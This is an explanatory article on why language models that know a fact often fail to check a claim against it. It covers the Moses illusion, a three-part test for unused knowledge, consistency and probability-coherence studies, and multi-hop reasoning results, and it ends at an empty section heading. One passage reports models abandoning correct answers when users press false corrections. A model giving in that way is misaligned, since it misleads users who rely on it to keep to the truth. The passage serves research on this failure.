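# When language models know the facts but do not check what a claim implies

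## What it takes to test a claim by its consequences

In an implication check, someone tests a claim by working out one of its consequences and comparing it with what they already know. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can correctly answer direct questions about a huge number of facts. But they sometimes go along with a claim that one of those facts rules out, because they don't work out what the claim implies. Such a fact is unused knowledge, meaning that the model can state it when asked directly but does not apply it when it matters.

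Suppose relatives tell a story in which a grandfather, born in 1931, fought at the Battle of the Somme. The battle took place in 1916, fifteen years before his birth, so the story is false. Checking this requires only one subtraction and the date of the battle, which is in any school history of the First World War. Now suppose a grandson pastes the story into a chatbot and asks for a short tribute to read at the funeral. To catch the mistake, the model has to complete five steps, and it can fail at any of them.

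| Step | In the Somme story | What failure looks like from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that a check is called for | A birth year and a datable event belong to one life, so they could clash | The tribute describes the trenches and never touches on dates |
| Derive a consequence | If he fought there, he was alive and old enough to fight during the battle | The model tests something harmless, such as whether British troops fought at the Somme, and passes the story |
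| Recall the relevant fact | The battle took place in 1916 | The model gives a wrong date for the battle, or none |
| Compare the two | 1916 − 1931 = −15 | Both years appear in the tribute, a line apart, with no objection |
| Act on the result | Tell the grandson that the story and the birth year cannot both be right | The model's working mentions the clash, and the tribute puts the man in the trenches anyway |

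All five failures can produce much the same tribute, so someone who reads only the finished text often cannot tell whether the model lacked the date of the battle, had it but did not check the story against it, or detected the conflict but did not mention it. Telling these apart requires further questions, such as asking for the date in a separate conversation. Responding well to the conflict also takes some judgement, because the man's birth year may be wrong or the story may be about his father. A useful reply would leave both possibilities open.

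### Knowing and accepting, in working terms

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model knows anything, but experiments need only a working definition. Here, a model knows a fact if it states the fact correctly in answer to differently worded questions that contain no contrary claim. A model accepts a claim in a prompt (the text a user gives it) if it builds on the claim without objecting. This definition excludes requests for fiction, where the user doesn't present the claim as true.

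A model can also accept a claim through training. It has done so if, after training on texts that assert the claim, it states or relies on the claim in new conversations where no one has brought it up. A false premise in a prompt normally affects only that conversation, but one accepted through training also affects later conversations with other people. This can happen even when the training texts warn that the claim is false.

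Most of what a model knows comes from next-token training. The training program feeds the network text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns many facts. It plausibly also learns to go along with what a text has already said, because a text that puts a man at the Somme in its first sentence usually still has him there in its second. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen texts or examples. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant, and researchers use it to plant a claim in a model and study what the model does with it.

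Many models now write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. A model can use the trace to check a claim, for example by writing down 1931 and 1916 and subtracting. If it does not write the check out, it has to do it through latent reasoning, inside the network. A trace gives the model room for a check but does not guarantee one, because the model can fill a long trace with other considerations, such as the tone of a funeral tribute.

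### Why no reasoner can check everything

Checking every claim against everything one knows is impossible, because each claim has endless consequences. If the grandfather fought at the Somme, then he crossed the Channel, somebody fed him, he owned boots at some point, and he was alive in 1916. It also follows logically that he fought at the Somme or the moon is made of cheese. Almost none of these consequences would help show that the story is false.

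Formal theories of knowledge long set this difficulty aside. In the logic that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), anyone who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, also knows *q*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* writes this principle as K(*p* → *q*) → (K*p* → K*q*), where K stands for "the agent knows that", and it holds in all the standard models of knowledge. If agents also know every logical truth, as is usually assumed, then they know every consequence of what they know. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. In these models, the grandson would already know that the story is false and would not need to check it.

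Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, objected that a belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime, and that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy could not infer them all. He argued that having beliefs requires making some of the sound inferences that look useful, though not necessarily all of them. This takes two abilities, picking useful inferences to attempt and succeeding at some of those attempts. Someone who spends the day deducing "*p* and *p*" from *p* makes no mistakes but fails at the picking, which corresponds to the first of the five steps. Cherniak added that the two abilities depend on each other and need not be separate mental processes. Likewise, the five steps divide up a task and need not match separate processes in a network.

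Cherniak also included memory in his account. Suppose a man knows that his trumpet practice always angers the landlord. If he has that in mind when he notices himself practising, he can hardly miss the conclusion that he is angering the landlord. If he isn't thinking of one of those two facts, the inference becomes much harder, although the logic is the same. Unused knowledge looks much like this second case.

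A reasoner also has to find the one useful consequence without first going through the useless ones. This is the wider form of the frame problem. The narrow form, from 1969, was how to write down in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* counts it as more or less solved. The wide form concerns relevance. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard can ignore the room temperature, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A computer can easily look up everything it has stored about cups and spoons, but working out that the spoon matters is hard. Philosophers posed the puzzle for machines that store their beliefs as sentences, which language models do not do, and they disagree about how far it applies to neural networks. A very similar problem does arise in practice, for instance when a user asks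 whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash and the answer depends on the unstated fact that the car has to get there.

### How often people miss the contradiction

Psychologists have studied the human version of this failure since 1981, when Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on the "Moses illusion". When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty, yet participants still answered 52.3% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong with them. When participants judged statements true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. When the statement named Nixon in place of Moses, the illusion disappeared.

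Missing knowledge explains very little of the Moses illusion. In one experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach, participants also answered a plain question about each underlying fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. Excluding the items for which a participant got the plain question wrong lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%, as Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys point out in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (2025).

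The leading explanation is partial matching. People compare a sentence with memory only roughly, and Moses is similar enough to Noah to go unnoticed, since both are Old Testament figures with stories about water. *The Moses illusion* quotes Park and Reder, who describe detection as two passes. The first looks for a possible mismatch, and the second, a careful inspection, begins only if the first finds one. Otherwise, people don't use what they know to catch the error.

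Beucler and colleagues made participants give a first answer under time pressure, with a second task occupying their attention, and then let them think for as long as they liked. Some people caught the error in the question even when rushed. Those who missed it were less confident than they were on sound questions, so they had registered part of the mismatch without changing their answer. At least some human failures therefore happen after the first of the five steps.

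The Moses question is a fairly easy test in one respect, because the false word directly contradicts a stored fact and readers don't have to infer anything. Barton and Sanford's experiments from 1993 come closer to an implication check. Their participants read a short passage about a disaster and then had to say where to bury the survivors. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis that tabulates twenty years of this research, lists a detection rate of 60% for that wording. When the question asked about burying the "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", only 17.5% objected. An injured person is alive, but the reader has to infer it, and the need for that one short inference seems to have prevented most of the detections. The setting also mattered. In another of the experiments, between 26% and 46% of people caught the error when the survivors came from a plane crash, against 73%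 to 93% for a bicycle crash. People knew just as well in both cases that the living aren't buried, but burial is a more natural topic after a plane crash, so the question fits better and readers scrutinize it less.

Repetition can also make a false claim more believable to people who know enough to reject it. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they meet it again. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of this effect, with 31,184 participants. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made statements more believable even when participants had the knowledge to judge them. Most psychologists had assumed that knowledge would block the effect, so that nobody would come to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean just from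 hearing it twice. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people first rely on whether a statement feels easy to process, and search their memory only when it does not.

Later evidence supports the finding more strongly than the explanation. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalysed seven earlier datasets using a corrected version of the rival model, in which memory comes first, and found that neither model was clearly better. A new experiment with 198 people then favoured the memory-first model. Repetition still had an effect on blatant falsehoods (a standardised effect of 0.17), but a smaller one than on plausible falsehoods (0.25). The article also gives a reason why false statements are harder to judge than true ones. A true statement resembles the memory that confirms it, but a person judging a false statement who has found the right memory must still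 take the comparison step of working out that the two conflict.

In a further experiment with 126 students, some participants read a relevant fact just before judging whether a statement was true. For example, they read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before judging the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. These hints made people far better at separating true statements from false ones than unrelated hints did, but they did not reduce the tendency to believe repeated statements more.

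Other prompts have had uneven results. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid people for right answers and fined them for wrong ones, but the Moses illusion shrank only slightly. Expertise in the subject reduces the illusion, an effect that Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested for in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*. Directing attention to the right place made a larger difference. In a French-language experiment that Büttner lists, people missed 9.2% of the errors when the sentence stressed the false word ("It was Moses who…") and 34.1% when it stressed another word. In a Dutch experiment, people missed 18.3% when the instructions put accuracy first and 32.9% when the instructions balanced accuracy with speed.

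Some of these gains may only reflect greater suspicion. In notes on a series of experiments from 1996, Büttner attributes much of the benefit of printing key words in capitals to a greater readiness to object, with less evidence that people had become better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. A count of caught errors therefore means little without a count of false alarms, which are objections to sound claims. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment, 98 students could answer "can't say" to any question, and did so for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones.

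## How to tell unused knowledge from missing knowledge

A model that leaves the grandfather at the Somme in its tribute may have failed to use what it knew, or it may not know the date of the battle or the rule that nobody fights in a battle before he is born. A model without the date needs more training data or a search tool, while a model that has both the date and the rule needs something that triggers a check.

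Speckmann and Unkelbach faced the same problem with people, so they also asked a plain question about each fact. An implication check needs one more question because it requires an inference that the Moses question does not.

### The three-part test

The tester sends three prompts for each false story, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence another.

| Part | In the Somme story | What a good answer shows |
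| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact question | "In what year did the Battle of the Somme take place?" | The model can recall 1916 |
| Conflict question | "A man was born in 1931. Could he have fought in a battle in 1916?" | The model can apply the rule when someone asks it to |
| Use prompt | The family story, with a request for a short tribute | The model checks the story unprompted |

The conflict question supplies both years on purpose, so that it tests the rule and nothing else. A wrong answer to the fact question points to a missing fact, and a wrong answer to the conflict question points to a missing rule. If the model gets both right and still writes the tribute without objecting, that item counts as unused knowledge. The unused-knowledge rate is then

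unused-knowledge rate = (items that fail in use although both direct answers were right) ÷ (all items where both direct answers were right)

Suppose a tester writes 100 false stories, and the model answers both direct questions correctly for 85 of them. In use, it handles 60 of those 85 properly and lets the other 25 through, so the rate of unused knowledge is 25/85, or about 29%. If it also lets through all 15 remaining stories, the raw failure rate is 40%, but that figure combines unused knowledge with missing knowledge. The 29% is also fairly rough, because with only 85 items the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 40%.

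The tester needs matching stories that are sound (the same grandfather, born in 1895), because a model that objected to everything would have an unused-knowledge rate of zero. A fair comparison between two models uses only the items that both know. Otherwise their rates are calculated over different items, and a weak model may know only the most famous dates, which are probably also the easiest to apply. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) compared three sizes of the Qwen 3.5 model on only the 78 questions that all three had answered correctly in two wordings.

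The rate does not show which of the five steps failed, because a failure at any of them adds one to the numerator.

An early experiment shows that a wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) put trivia questions to three small models of that year. They asked each question six times in a neutral setting and counted the fact as known only if all six answers were right, and as missing only if all six were wrong. Then they asked the known questions again in altered settings. The prompts contained no claim to reason from, so they did not need a conflict question. Even when the prompt asked for entirely factual answers, the models got 4% to 12% of the known items wrong. When the prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, they got 11% to 24% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for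 example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the neutral setting but answered Arctic fox in the "factual" one.

Simhi and colleagues then added a sentence asking for precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This sentence corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and setting, but never more than about 3% of the errors on missing facts. So the two labels correspond to different kinds of failure. But a fact that a model gets right in three out of six attempts is neither clearly known nor clearly missing.

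### When the fact question fails

A model that answers the fact question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model has stored from facts it can produce on demand. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it either complete the passage or answer a question about the fact. To see whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, one can ask where Oasis played their first gig, or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly in more than half of its gradable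 attempts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But the strongest models failed to produce 26% to 34% of them without a reasoning trace, and 11% or 12% even with one. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Rarity mattered more, with Gemini 3 Pro recalling 84.6% of stored facts from popular pages and 63.3% from obscure ones.

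In the three-part test, some items classed as "missing" are therefore stored facts that the question did not elicit. The unused-knowledge rate excludes them because it covers only facts the model can produce when asked. For the same reason, the fact question should ask for the fact in the direction the check requires. To catch the Somme story, a model has to get from the battle to the year, and a model that can name a battle fought in 1916 may not be able to do that.

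Strict grading can also make knowledge look missing. Dutta and colleagues examined eight supposed failures by one small DeepSeek model and found that three of the answers contained the right name. The grading program had rejected them because the name came inside a sentence.

### From paraphrases to constraint graphs

In 2021, before chatbots became common, Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank prompts that word the same facts in different ways. They measured how often a model gave the same answer across the different wordings. If a model completes "X was born in ___" and "X is originally from ___" with different cities, it is hard to say which city it "knows". ParaRel tests only the fact question, because the prompts being compared all concern the same fact.

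BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues published the same year, dealt with different facts linked by rules. It stored a model's yes/no answers about an object, and a solver (a program that searches for the best way to satisfy a set of rules) looked for answers that could not all be true. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, needed no handwritten rules. It used a second model to predict whether one answer supported or contradicted another, and a solver then chose the best compatible set.

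A small invented example shows how such a solver works. Suppose a model gives three answers about dolphins, each with a weight from 0 to 10 for how firmly it gives that answer:

- A dolphin is a fish: yes (weight 6)
- A dolphin is a mammal: yes (weight 9)
- A dolphin has gills: no (weight 8)

Each answer is a point in the graph, and each rule is a line between two points. One line joins "fish" to "gills", because every fish has gills, and another joins "mammal" to "fish", because no mammal is a fish. The model answered that a dolphin is a fish, that it is a mammal and that it has no gills, which breaks both rules. Five of the eight possible combinations of yes and no satisfy both rules, and the solver picks the one that overturns the least weight. It changes "fish" to no, which overturns a weight of 6, because keeping "fish" would mean changing both "gills" and "mammal", with a total weight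 of 17.

The solver gets the right result here only because the weights are favourable. If the model gave "fish" a weight of 9, "mammal" 4 and "gills" 3, the solver would keep "fish" and reverse the other two answers, because their combined weight is only 7. It would then conclude that a dolphin has gills and is not a mammal. The solver finds the contradiction in both cases, but its only information about dolphins is the model's own answers.

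In 2023, Xiang Lisa Li's group at Stanford had models answer a question and then, in a separate prompt, judge whether the answer was correct. A model that rejects its own answer has some ability that it did not use when answering. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to detecting unused knowledge, but the model is still told outright to check its answer. None of the four includes a use prompt, so they can show that a model's answers conflict but not whether the model would notice such a conflict in ordinary work.

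### Contradictions in newer models

Later studies applied the same idea to models that answer in sentences and can reason first. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) had models compare the birth dates of 20 historical figures in pairs. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier person to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the names can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, which is impossible if the arrows form a loop, such as from A to B to C and back to A. The inconsistency score is the share of arrows that point backward in the best order a program finds. For recent figures such as Steve Jobs, GPT-4o scored 1.1% and the reasoning model o4-mini scored 3.7%. For medieval figures, they scored 13.7% and 14.7%.

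In a separate test, Lin and colleagues gave models contradictory descriptions of where objects lay on a map. They told the models to work out where one object lay relative to another, or to answer "INCONSISTENT". Across 380 such maps, GPT-4o detected the contradiction 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58%, o1-mini 91% and o4-mini 99%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the low scores are out of date. The high scores are also easy to overrate, because the prompt contained every relation and offered the right answer as an option. The models had nothing to recall and did not have to notice on their own that they should check. And since all the maps were contradictory, a model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%.

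o4-mini could find nearly every contradiction in a map it was given, yet its own answers about medieval birth dates contradicted one another fairly often. Missing knowledge is plainly part of the explanation, since a model unsure of a date may use a different one each time. But supplying the facts to two other models did not make them consistent. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the facts, its accuracy on the release dates of artworks rose by 65 percentage points, to 80%, while its inconsistency score on the same artworks fell by only about one point. With Qwen2-7B, inconsistency rose on all five datasets.

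The conflict question has a similar weakness, because a model may apply a rule in one wording but not in another. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and four reformulations of each. Some reformulations changed only the grammar, while others changed the logical form, such as from "if it rains, the ground is wet" to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". An implication check often relies on that second form, as in "if he fought, he was alive, and he was not alive, so he did not fight".

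| Model (tested April 2026) | Original question right | All five versions right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini handled 98.7% of the passive-voice versions but only 72.4% of the "if not" versions, so it struggled with the logic, not with unfamiliar phrasing. Longer reasoning raised its overall score across the five versions to 85.4%. The same setting left GPT-5.4 at 86.6% overall, because a new error cancelled out the gains. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times. A tester who asked each conflict question in only one wording would miss most of this.

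### Probabilities that do not add up

A model's degrees of confidence can also contradict each other. If a model gives a 70% chance that a claim is true and, in another conversation, a 60% chance that it is false, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. We can tell this without knowing whether the claim is true, so this kind of test works even for questions about the future.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use an old result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A set of probabilities is coherent (it fits together under the laws of probability) exactly when no gambler who bets at those odds can be certain of a profit. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations and written *z*, with one question per conversation. In one case the model's answers were:

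- *z* is between −1 and 0: 0.4000
- *z* is between 0 and 1: 0.3833
- *z* is between −1 and 1: 0.8167

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to the third's, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A gambler who bets a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and a third of a unit against the wide one makes about 0.011 units whatever the stock does. With 14 related questions, such sets of bets are hard to spot by eye. A linear program (a standard method for finding the best value under a list of constraints) can find the largest guaranteed profit across all of them.

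The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, did better than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence nearly vanished. The model could give consistent numbers when asked the questions together but did so less reliably when asked each one separately, which resembles unused knowledge fairly closely.

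In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) checked a simpler rule, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. The sums were off by an average of 0.064 for Jev, a model that its developer built to output probabilities in place of text. For Qwen3.8-27B, the error depended on how the probabilities were obtained. It was 0.122 when the model wrote them out and 0.293 when the experimenters read them off its next-token predictions for "yes" and "no". With the second method, the model leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

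In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5 followed that rule almost perfectly. It estimated Trump's and Biden's chances of winning various states in 2020, and its two figures for a state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by about 25 percentage points. Yet in 18.8% of its judgments about two results together, it rated the pair as more likely than one of the results alone, which cannot be true. People made this error 58.5% of the time. GPT-5 could see its last seven answers, and the questions about single states came first, so it could usually choose a figure for Biden that fit the one it had just given for Trump. That may explain some of the difference in its performance on the two rules.

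### What the direct questions give away

The main weakness of the three-part test is that a direct question points the model to the relevant fact, which the model has to find itself in ordinary use. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, measured this with Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. They took 25 facts and placed a falsehood about each in five kinds of prompt. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when a question about something else presupposed it (took it for granted without asserting it), but for only one to four when the prompt asserted it and then asked for the truth.

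The conflict question hints at even more, because it raises the possibility of a conflict. "Could he have fought in a battle in 1916?" also sounds like a question whose answer is no. The tester should therefore include men born in 1895, or a model that always answers no will appear to know the rule. Even with that control, right answers to both direct questions show what a model can do when someone points it to the problem. They don't show how easily it recalls the fact without such hints.

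The surrounding conversation also affects which facts a model produces. Dutta and colleagues pressed models with false corrections of facts they had just stated correctly. In 46 conversations where Llama 3.2 3B had given in, they then repeated the original question and told the model to disregard any earlier claims. It answered correctly in 16 cases when it could see the whole conversation, and in 42 when the earlier conversation contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. The user in this experiment kept insisting, so the rates don't carry over to a grandson who merely pastes in a story. But the wording of the pressure also mattered. Across twelve alternative scripts, models gave in less often than with the standard script, by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. An unused-knowledge rate based on a single wording of the use prompt could be off by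 a similar amount.

Consistency tests have a different weakness, because they compare a model's answers only with one another. A model that dates the Somme to 1951 can accept the grandfather's story without contradicting itself. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their checks by always giving each of three possible labels a probability of one third, which would convey nothing about the case. Measurements of recent models also show a gap between consistency and correctness. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had models including GPT-6-Luna judge how events in a story relate in time, then adjusted their answers to remove every contradiction. The adjustment raised the share of correct answers over all pairs of events. But on a score that gives rare relations, such as partial overlap, the same weight as common ones, it changed the results of the four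 main models by at most 0.013 in either direction. The three-part test avoids this problem by grading the fact question against the true answer, so it works only for claims whose truth the tester already knows.

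## Joining known facts to test ages and dates

Claims about ages and dates suit the three-part test well because a tester can look up the true years and connect them with simple arithmetic. Checking such a claim nearly always requires multi-hop reasoning, which means joining two or more separate facts to reach an answer.

### The arithmetic of ages and lifespans

A person's age in a given year is that year minus the birth year, or one less if the birthday is still to come. Nikola Tesla was born in July 1856 and died in January 1943. Subtracting the years gives 87, but he was 86, because he died six months before his birthday. A check that uses only years can be off by one, so it can't settle a claim that depends on a difference of one year.

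Whether two people could have met depends on their lifespans. They could have met only if the later of the two births came before the earlier of the two deaths. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, extend this rule to groups of any size, working in whole years:

latest birth year ≤ earliest death year

Suppose someone claims that Rutherford B. Hayes, US president from 1877 to 1881, once met Dwight D. Eisenhower, who took office in 1953. Hayes lived from 1822 to 1893 and Eisenhower from 1890 to 1969. The later birth (1890) came before the earlier death (1893), so their lives overlapped. The age rule gives 1893 − 1890 = 3, less one because Hayes died in January and Eisenhower's birthday was in October. Eisenhower was therefore two when Hayes died, so they could have met but could not have discussed politics. When Wongchamcharoen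 and Glasserman tried this pair on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, it answered that the two couldn't have met before it had written out any dates. It then wrote out the overlap from 1890 to 1893 and reversed its answer.

The order of the lookups affects how hard the check is. Both names are in the Hayes question, so a model can look up the two men's dates separately and then compare them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues instead ask for the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model needs her birth year, 1984, before it can look up the host. A family story that the grandfather went to school with the man who commanded the British army at the Somme has the same structure. The model has to identify Douglas Haig before it can look up his birth year,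 1861.

### Two lookups without writing anything down

A model produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers in order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why this makes it hard to do one lookup after another. Earlier research suggests that a network stores a fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the layers that supply Johansson's birth year come after the ones that store the Olympic hosts, the year arrives too late for the second lookup. Writing "1984" avoids the problem because the year becomes input for the next token and passes through all the layers.

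In 2022, Press and colleagues named the resulting failure the compositionality gap, which measures how often a model fails a two-hop question although it can answer both of the single questions behind it. They found a sizeable gap in several models. The measure resembles the unused-knowledge rate, except that the user asks the combined question outright, so the model does not have to notice that it should join the two facts. In a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, results varied widely between kinds of fact. *Hopping Too Late*, by Biran and colleagues in the same year, examined the networks' internal workings. According to a summary by Balesni and colleagues, the network often completed the first lookup, but its later layers did not use the result. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a disconnect between forming the intermediate fact and reasoning with it.

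Right answers are hard to interpret too, because if training texts often mention Johansson and the United States together, a model can name the host country without working out 1984. Yang and colleagues dealt with this by excluding prompts whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by using invented facts. They taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models saw each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 such chains, the training also included two-hop questions with answers, which gave the models examples of how to join facts. For 243 other chains, the two-hop questions were kept for the test. On these, the models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well when they could write out the steps, but they did no better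 than chance without written steps.

Bad layer order can't be the whole explanation, because two facts stored in random layers would fall in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should then have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into its earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but the model still couldn't join them. Rewarding the network for internally representing the middle name, "Hay", didn't help either, because the effect didn't carry over to new names. They suspect that the model represents "Hay" differently as the answer to one lookup than as the starting point for another. The broader assumption that successive hops occupy successive layers is also in question, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as a hypothesis to test.

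Llama 3 8B did better in other conditions. It joined some of the invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt, and it could sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. For example, after learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the models knew the real fact about 65% of the time and answered the joined question about 20% of the time. So these models could join facts in a single pass, but did so for only about a third of the facts they knew.

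Berglund and colleagues described a related limit on retrieval, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with dates in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*. They asked models questions such as who was US president in 2012, then reversed them by asking when Obama was president. GPT-4 got 31.4% of the forward questions right, but it got both directions right for only 16.5%. Five smaller models failed the reversed version of 55% to 68% of the forward questions they had answered correctly.

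### What newer models can join

Later models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from real facts that rarely occur together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A model that only subtracted the years would name element 87, but the answer is element 86. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) got 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose to 60% and 34%. These filler tokens carry no information about the answer, but they let the network do more computation before it answers. They also raised Claude Opus 4's two-hop score from 17% to 31%. On four-hop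 questions, every model was at or near chance.

The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt couldn't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores. Missing knowledge was not the obstacle for Claude Opus 4.5, at least, since it answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first.

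Many age checks are easier than these chains because they only combine two facts that can be recalled independently. Greenblatt tested this case too, by asking models to add an element's atomic number to the age at which someone died. Two of the best models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, got 91.5% and 85.1% of these sums right, again without written steps. In January 2023, Leo Gao had predicted that models would keep struggling with such sums, and set a deadline of 2026 for one about uranium and the mathematician Euler. Both models got that one right in all 128 attempts. But they usually failed when they had to use the sum to look up another fact. When asked to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts, Gemini 3 Pro got 36% right and Opus 4.5 got 7.3%.

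Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, still showed the gap in October 2026. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning off in models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families and asked questions such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They used only chains for which the model knew each fact. From memory, the three models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed in with 16 decoy chains, all three correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Because of the same weakness, a model that learns a new fact may miss some of its consequences. For example, it may know who has just become president and whom that person married, yet fail to name the president's spouse.

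Having the dates in the prompt does not help every model, though. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed the birth years of three people and showed which of them three other people shared a birth year with. The models then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. The much larger models in ImplicitHop easily handled harder versions of the task, so size and amount of training seem to matter a great deal.

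The strongest result so far comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts and told both models not to reason. The API reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 samples from each model. One question requires a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol answered correctly 30% of the time. Subramani then added to the steps required by describing Belgrade instead of naming it.

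| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. Astra is a looped model, so it runs information through the same layers more than once, and a fact stored in an early layer is available again on the next round. This may explain Astra's higher limit and fits the layer problem well, but it is only a hypothesis. OpenAI credits the model's greater intelligence, which Subramani finds unsatisfying as an explanation. The test was small and informal, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

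### Sorting events and spotting anachronisms

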